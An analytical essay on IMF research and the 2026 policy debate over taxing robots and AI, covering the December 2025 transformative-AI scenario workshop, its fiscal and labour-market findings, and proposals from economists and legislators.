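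Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning arrived at a similarly modest tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. Brollo and colleagues cite this range and add that more disruptive technology calls for a higher tax. But Costinot and Werning found in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the best tax rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. The two statements are consistent only if "disruptive" means that each additional robot widens pay gaps more, not just that there are more robots.

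Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo also made a case for taxing automation. In their 2020 model, as Brollo and colleagues describe it, the tax discourages firms from automating tasks where machines are barely more productive than people. The tax is the best policy only if the government can't freely change its general taxes on labour and capital. If it can, taxing capital more heavily relative to labour is enough. Dabla-Norris and her co-authors recommend something close to this.

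The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. In the invented country above, replacing immediate deduction with slow deduction costs a software buyer 6 percent of the purchase price (25 percent of the 24 percent difference in deductions), which is more than Costinot and Werning's robot tax. A government could therefore end this tax break and discourage automation about as much as many robot tax supporters want, without having to define a robot.

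Generative AI also weakens one of the arguments for a special tax. Robots mostly replaced routine workers, so slowing the adoption of robots could reduce inequality. AI can also do the work of well-paid professionals, and a tax that protected their jobs might increase inequality. The argument about the harm from sudden job losses still applies, because long searches for work are harmful in well-paid occupations too.

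### AI taxes in late 2026

By late 2026 the American debate over taxing AI had moved well beyond robots. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI revenue and layoffs, among others. Ramzanali also points to tax breaks that help finance the AI boom, including bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct much of an investment's cost early. In one poll Ramzanali cites, 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

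Politicians have proposed several taxes on AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren is a leading supporter of taxing the industry, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Osmonbekov reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) that Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* contrasts this with a broader bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to create a public AI wealth fund. Sanders planned a one-time tax that would give the public half the shares of leading AI companies, according to a New York Times article quoted by TaxProf Blog.

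Economists disagree about what such taxes should do. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, has called a tax on computing power a sensible way to slow automation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, rejects the whole case for AI taxes, including the claims that labour's share of income has declined and that the tax code favours capital. If Cato is right, the 2024 paper's argument for taxing capital more is also much weaker.

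In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) oppose taxing robots or computing power for now, as the 2024 paper does, but they would rely more on consumption taxes than on capital taxes. They accept token taxes on consumers if businesses are exempt, since taxing business use would add to costs at every stage of production. Such a tax could raise money but would do little to stop employers from replacing workers. If AI systems eventually run companies and reinvest nearly everything they earn, Korinek and Lockwood would consider taxing the resources those systems accumulate.

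Gordon and Patel take the position closest to Dabla-Norris's in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, an August 2026 article for the Tax Policy Center. They argue that a narrow AI tax can't both slow adoption and raise much money, because discouraging AI use shrinks the tax base. They would tax capital income more effectively instead. As evidence, they cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which AI growth reduces projected American federal debt in every scenario. The reduction is largest when workers lose jobs and the gains go to the wealthy, which suggests that a shift from wages to capital needn't reduce total revenue if AI also raises growth. Even then, debt keeps rising relative to GDP, but it would fall below its current share if the government taxed those capital gains at ordinary income tax rates.

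## The IMF's work on transformative AI in 2025 and 2026

On 24 January 2025, Dabla-Norris spoke at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the IMF's work independently of management. The seminar was about jobs, growth and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. She spent most of the talk on the 2024 paper on generative AI, but began with how widely forecasts of AI's effect on output differed. Her IMF colleagues had estimated an increase of 10 to 16 percent over a decade, while McKinsey's figures implied about 20 percent.

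### An index of existential worry

Dabla-Norris then showed an index of concern about existential risk. IMF staff had calculated it from the share of articles in Factiva, a news database, that contained keywords about threats to human existence. They set the index at 1 for 1989, and it stood at 350 in 2023.

The index is based on the share of articles that use these words, so it doesn't rise just because the database grows. But it doesn't measure how common such articles are. The 2023 value of 350 represents 0.035 percent of articles if one in a million used these words in 1989, but 3.5 percent if one in ten thousand did.

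An index like this can show when newspapers started paying attention to a subject, but not how likely a catastrophe is or whether journalists believe in one, because an article dismissing the danger counts as much as one warning of it. A single event can also move the index sharply. In May 2023, for example, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a short public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and newspapers around the world covered it. According to the heading on her slide, the risks themselves "have surged", which the data can't establish.

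A second index measured the share of AI articles that mentioned job losses near words such as "risk" or "threat". Dabla-Norris presented existential concern as centred on jobs, but unemployment and extinction are different problems, and the two indexes count different articles. Her policy advice that day covered taxes, benefits and training, none of which would make a catastrophe less likely.

### The December 2025 workshop

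At a workshop on 10 and 11 December 2025, the IMF took up a case that the 2024 paper had not modelled, in which machines quickly take over most cognitive work. Its co-organizer was the University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which the economist Anton Korinek had launched that August, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Korinek, who later opposed robot taxes in his paper with Lockwood, also advises the AI company Anthropic on economics.

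The programme for the IMF's *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a keynote by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Lennart Heim of RAND and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind spoke about the technology. Dabla-Norris moderated the panel on society and governance, whose speakers were Stephanie Bell of the Partnership on AI, Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank. Anh Nguyen of the IMF presented fiscal policy research he had done with Dabla-Norris and Daniel Garcia-Macia.

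*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF Note, summarizes both days. The IMF dates it to 3 April 2026 on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. Its eleven authors wrote it "under the guidance of" Dabla-Norris, according to the title page. The library record inside also lists her as an author, but the recommended citation does not name her. Much of the text reports what participants said, so its findings aren't necessarily her views.

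Several of the papers presented on the first day bear on how much tax governments could collect. Ben Jones of Northwestern University argued that bottlenecks may limit growth even if AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks. A simplified case shows why. Suppose AI makes workers k times as fast at a share s of their work and does nothing for the rest, and firms need all the tasks in fixed proportions. Output then rises by a factor of

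1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

The range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does each one. If AI speeds up half the work tenfold, output rises by a factor of 1.8. A thousandfold speedup of the same half raises output by a factor of just under 2, but a tenfold speedup of 90 percent of the work raises it by a factor of 5.3.

Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Körding divide the economy into work people can do on a computer and work they must do in person. As AI takes over the first kind, workers move to the second. Wages may rise at first, but they can fall later if too many people crowd into physical work while the supply of buildings and equipment stays fixed. This usefully corrects the 2024 model, in which displaced workers moved to a growing second sector and ended up with higher wages.

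Neil Thompson presented research with David Autor on expertise. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of driving a taxi, which let more people do the job but held down pay. Proofreading software took over the simple tasks and left the difficult ones, so fewer people did the work and they earned more. Counting jobs "exposed" to AI doesn't distinguish between these effects.

AI could also raise the cost of public debt before it raises incomes. In research by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, investors who expect transformative AI push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates before it arrives. An indebted government would need larger surpluses during those years, even if later growth made the debt easier to carry. Barhoumi and colleagues add that there was little sign in real interest rates that markets expected extremely fast growth soon.

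### Two ways for AI to spread

The second day was a closed scenario exercise that the IMF developed with the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on how societies could share the wealth AI creates. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts took part, in six groups. The organizers gave each group one scenario and a set of subjects to discuss. In the first session, the groups assumed that governments kept their existing policies. In the second, they discussed how governments would respond.

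Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years and, by the early 2030s, be technically able to do most cognitive and physical work, partly through robots. The organizers took this timeline from the heads of leading AI companies and acknowledged that it was much faster than the typical economic forecast. The scenarios differed in how quickly AI would spread.

| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
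|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Many countries restrict AI and protect existing jobs | Governments impose few limits |
| Services | Licensing rules and costly human supervision slow adoption | AI works in finance, health care and education with little supervision |
| Robots | Safety and employment rules hold them back | Robots spread through factories, mines and building sites, and build more robots |
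| Companies | In 2027 investors begin to doubt AI profits, and firms that financed data centres get into trouble | A few large AI firms dominate, and some businesses have almost no employees |

The IMF doesn't use "baseline" to mean the future it considers most likely. Barhoumi and colleagues write that policymakers can't assume any single AI future, and even the slower scenario includes machines that most economists didn't expect so soon.

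Discussions like these can show how one problem leads to another and which policies might work in both scenarios, but not how likely either scenario is or how large its effects would be. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers can't tell whether a conclusion came from a specialist or whether others in the room disagreed. Some conclusions about a scenario may rest on the judgment of only seven or eight people. The outside institutions were mostly American universities, think tanks and research bodies, along with Google DeepMind and the Federal Reserve. They included no trade union, finance ministry or institution from a developing country.

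Some of the results were also built into the scenarios. The description of runaway diffusion already included AI displacing many jobs and a few firms dominating, so participants unsurprisingly expected displacement and concentration.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper on Anthropic's website, includes a scenario of extreme change in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. The paper places this far beyond mainstream forecasts, such as Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Modelled numbers like these depend on assumptions, but others can check them and a finance ministry can put them into a budget projection.

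### Jobs, taxes and benefits in the two scenarios

Participants expected productivity to rise in both scenarios, and faster in the runaway one. Much of the gain would go to capital owners and some highly skilled workers whose jobs AI complements. In the baseline scenario, licensing rules, unions and political influence would protect older workers. Younger, less experienced workers would be more likely to lose work, and some would stop looking for jobs. The American payroll data from 2025 show a similar age pattern, which makes this one of the more credible results.

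Fewer jobs would reduce revenue from wage taxes, even if the remaining workers earned more. Higher corporate taxes would replace only part of the lost revenue, because companies can move their profits and countries compete to attract them. Countries that import AI services would have the worst problem, since they would lose wages while the profits went abroad.

Barhoumi and colleagues therefore recommend taxing economic rents, which are profits above the minimum return investors need. In principle, a government can tax these heavily without discouraging investment. They also favour taxing capital income when it reaches individuals. Shareholders usually find it harder to move country than companies do to move profits, so a tax on shareholders is harder to avoid, though it raises little revenue for a country whose residents own few AI shares. Barhoumi and colleagues also favour using AI to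 catch evasion.

Unemployment insurance would work less well too. It is normally based on a person's previous job and designed for people who will find another, and fewer people would meet either condition if there were fewer jobs. Participants wanted benefits that governments could expand quickly and pay to people without a recent work record. They were also doubtful about retraining, because AI may take over the new occupation before a worker has finished learning it.

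In more extreme cases they expected pressure for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The Note treats this as an option to consider and doesn't recommend it. Paying everyone a tenth of GDP per person each year would cost a tenth of GDP, minus any savings from benefits it replaced. A country would be most likely to need such a payment in the runaway scenario, when its taxes on wages were bringing in the least. Funding it would therefore depend on first taxing capital or rents successfully, which participants doubted countries could do on their own.

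Participants expected inequality between countries to widen. Poorer countries would grow faster than before, but advanced economies would gain more, especially the United States. Robots could make it cheap to manufacture in rich countries again, which would prevent poor countries from developing as many have, by exporting goods made with low-cost labour. Migration to rich countries would probably fall as they needed fewer workers. In the baseline scenario, though, some displaced workers might move to countries that hadn't yet automated their jobs.

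### How the advice changed after 2024

The workshop led to *AI Futures: Planning for Transformative Scenarios before They Hit*, a separate article by Dabla-Norris and Korinek for the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank. Barhoumi and colleagues describe their Note as extending the article's discussion.

Her other new work on the subject is *From Insurance to Reallocation*, a paper with Garcia-Macia and Nguyen, who both worked with her on the 2024 paper. The IMF listed it as forthcoming in April 2026. Barhoumi and colleagues cite it for the view that governments should help workers change jobs, through retraining, better job matching and wage insurance, and shouldn't try to hold back the technology. That view is the clearest evidence of her position after the workshop, and it is close to her position in 2024.

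Much of the Note's advice also follows the 2024 paper, including its support for stronger taxes on capital income and its rejection of robot taxes. The main additions are for cases in which many people can no longer realistically expect to find another job. In 2024 Dabla-Norris and her co-authors wanted to extend unemployment insurance and advised against universal payments for the time being. By 2026 the discussion included benefits with no link to employment, and a basic income if displacement became severe enough. The Note also gives more attention to international tax cooperation and to publicly funded AI that smaller firms could use.

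It also pays more attention to the delivery of help. People often don't claim help they are entitled to, because the forms are complicated or they feel ashamed to ask. A scheme with generous terms may therefore do little in a crisis.

The advice on robot taxes should have changed more than it did. In the 2024 simulation, an automation tax did better when workers had great difficulty changing sectors, as they would in the runaway scenario. The Note repeats the warning against "blunt" robot taxes without discussing that result.

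### The October 2026 meetings

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, came to the October 2026 meetings in Bangkok warning that AI could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). In a speech in Singapore on 7 October, she had said the AI boom was bypassing most countries outside a group with strong technology industries, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt and regulate AI* (2026).

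Georgieva's policy advice in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) was much closer to the 2024 paper than to the runaway scenario. She recommended keeping unemployment insurance, expanding training and making sure taxes neither favour nor impede automation too much. She thought AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would leave output about 5 percent higher. She saw no apparent effect on the overall job market so far, although IMF research on Asia and the Pacific had found that demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. She also asked governments to re-examine their medium-term budget plans, because AI could shrink the tax base even as it raised growth.

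Georgieva said on a panel on 16 October that the net effect on jobs was positive but that many of the new jobs would be in services, which "don't pay a lot" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). If so, a country could keep most people employed and still lose tax revenue, because low-paid workers usually pay a smaller share of their income in taxes.

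Adrian Brown, the founder of the Windfall Trust, presented estimates of AI's effect on government revenue at a session called "Rethinking Taxation for the AI Era". His organisation had modelled the public finances of the mostly rich OECD countries, assuming that AI displaces about 30 percent of labour within ten years. In this scenario, government revenue falls by 3 to 4 percent, or by about 8 percent if income and profits also move abroad, according to bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ หวั่นแรงงานถูกแทนที่ทำรายได้รัฐหด กำไรบิ๊กเทคกระจุกตัวไม่กี่ประเทศ* (2026). Extra welfare spending could bring the total pressure on budgets above 10 percent.

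For a government that collects 40 percent of GDP, an 8 percent loss of revenue is 3.2 percent of GDP. Without the movement of income abroad, the loss is 1.2 to 1.6 percent of GDP. So at least half of the 3.2 percent comes from companies earning or reporting their profits abroad, which a country can't easily control through its own tax rates. This may help explain why Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner found that AI would reduce projected American debt. Many of the companies that would collect those profits are based in the United States, while most OECD members would be paying them.

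Brown's figures describe what would happen if AI displaced 30 percent of labour, which he wasn't predicting. He wanted governments to start testing their budgets against such a case. *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026) reports that in early November the IMF still wasn't proposing an AI tax, but said tax systems must adapt because AI may shrink taxable income.
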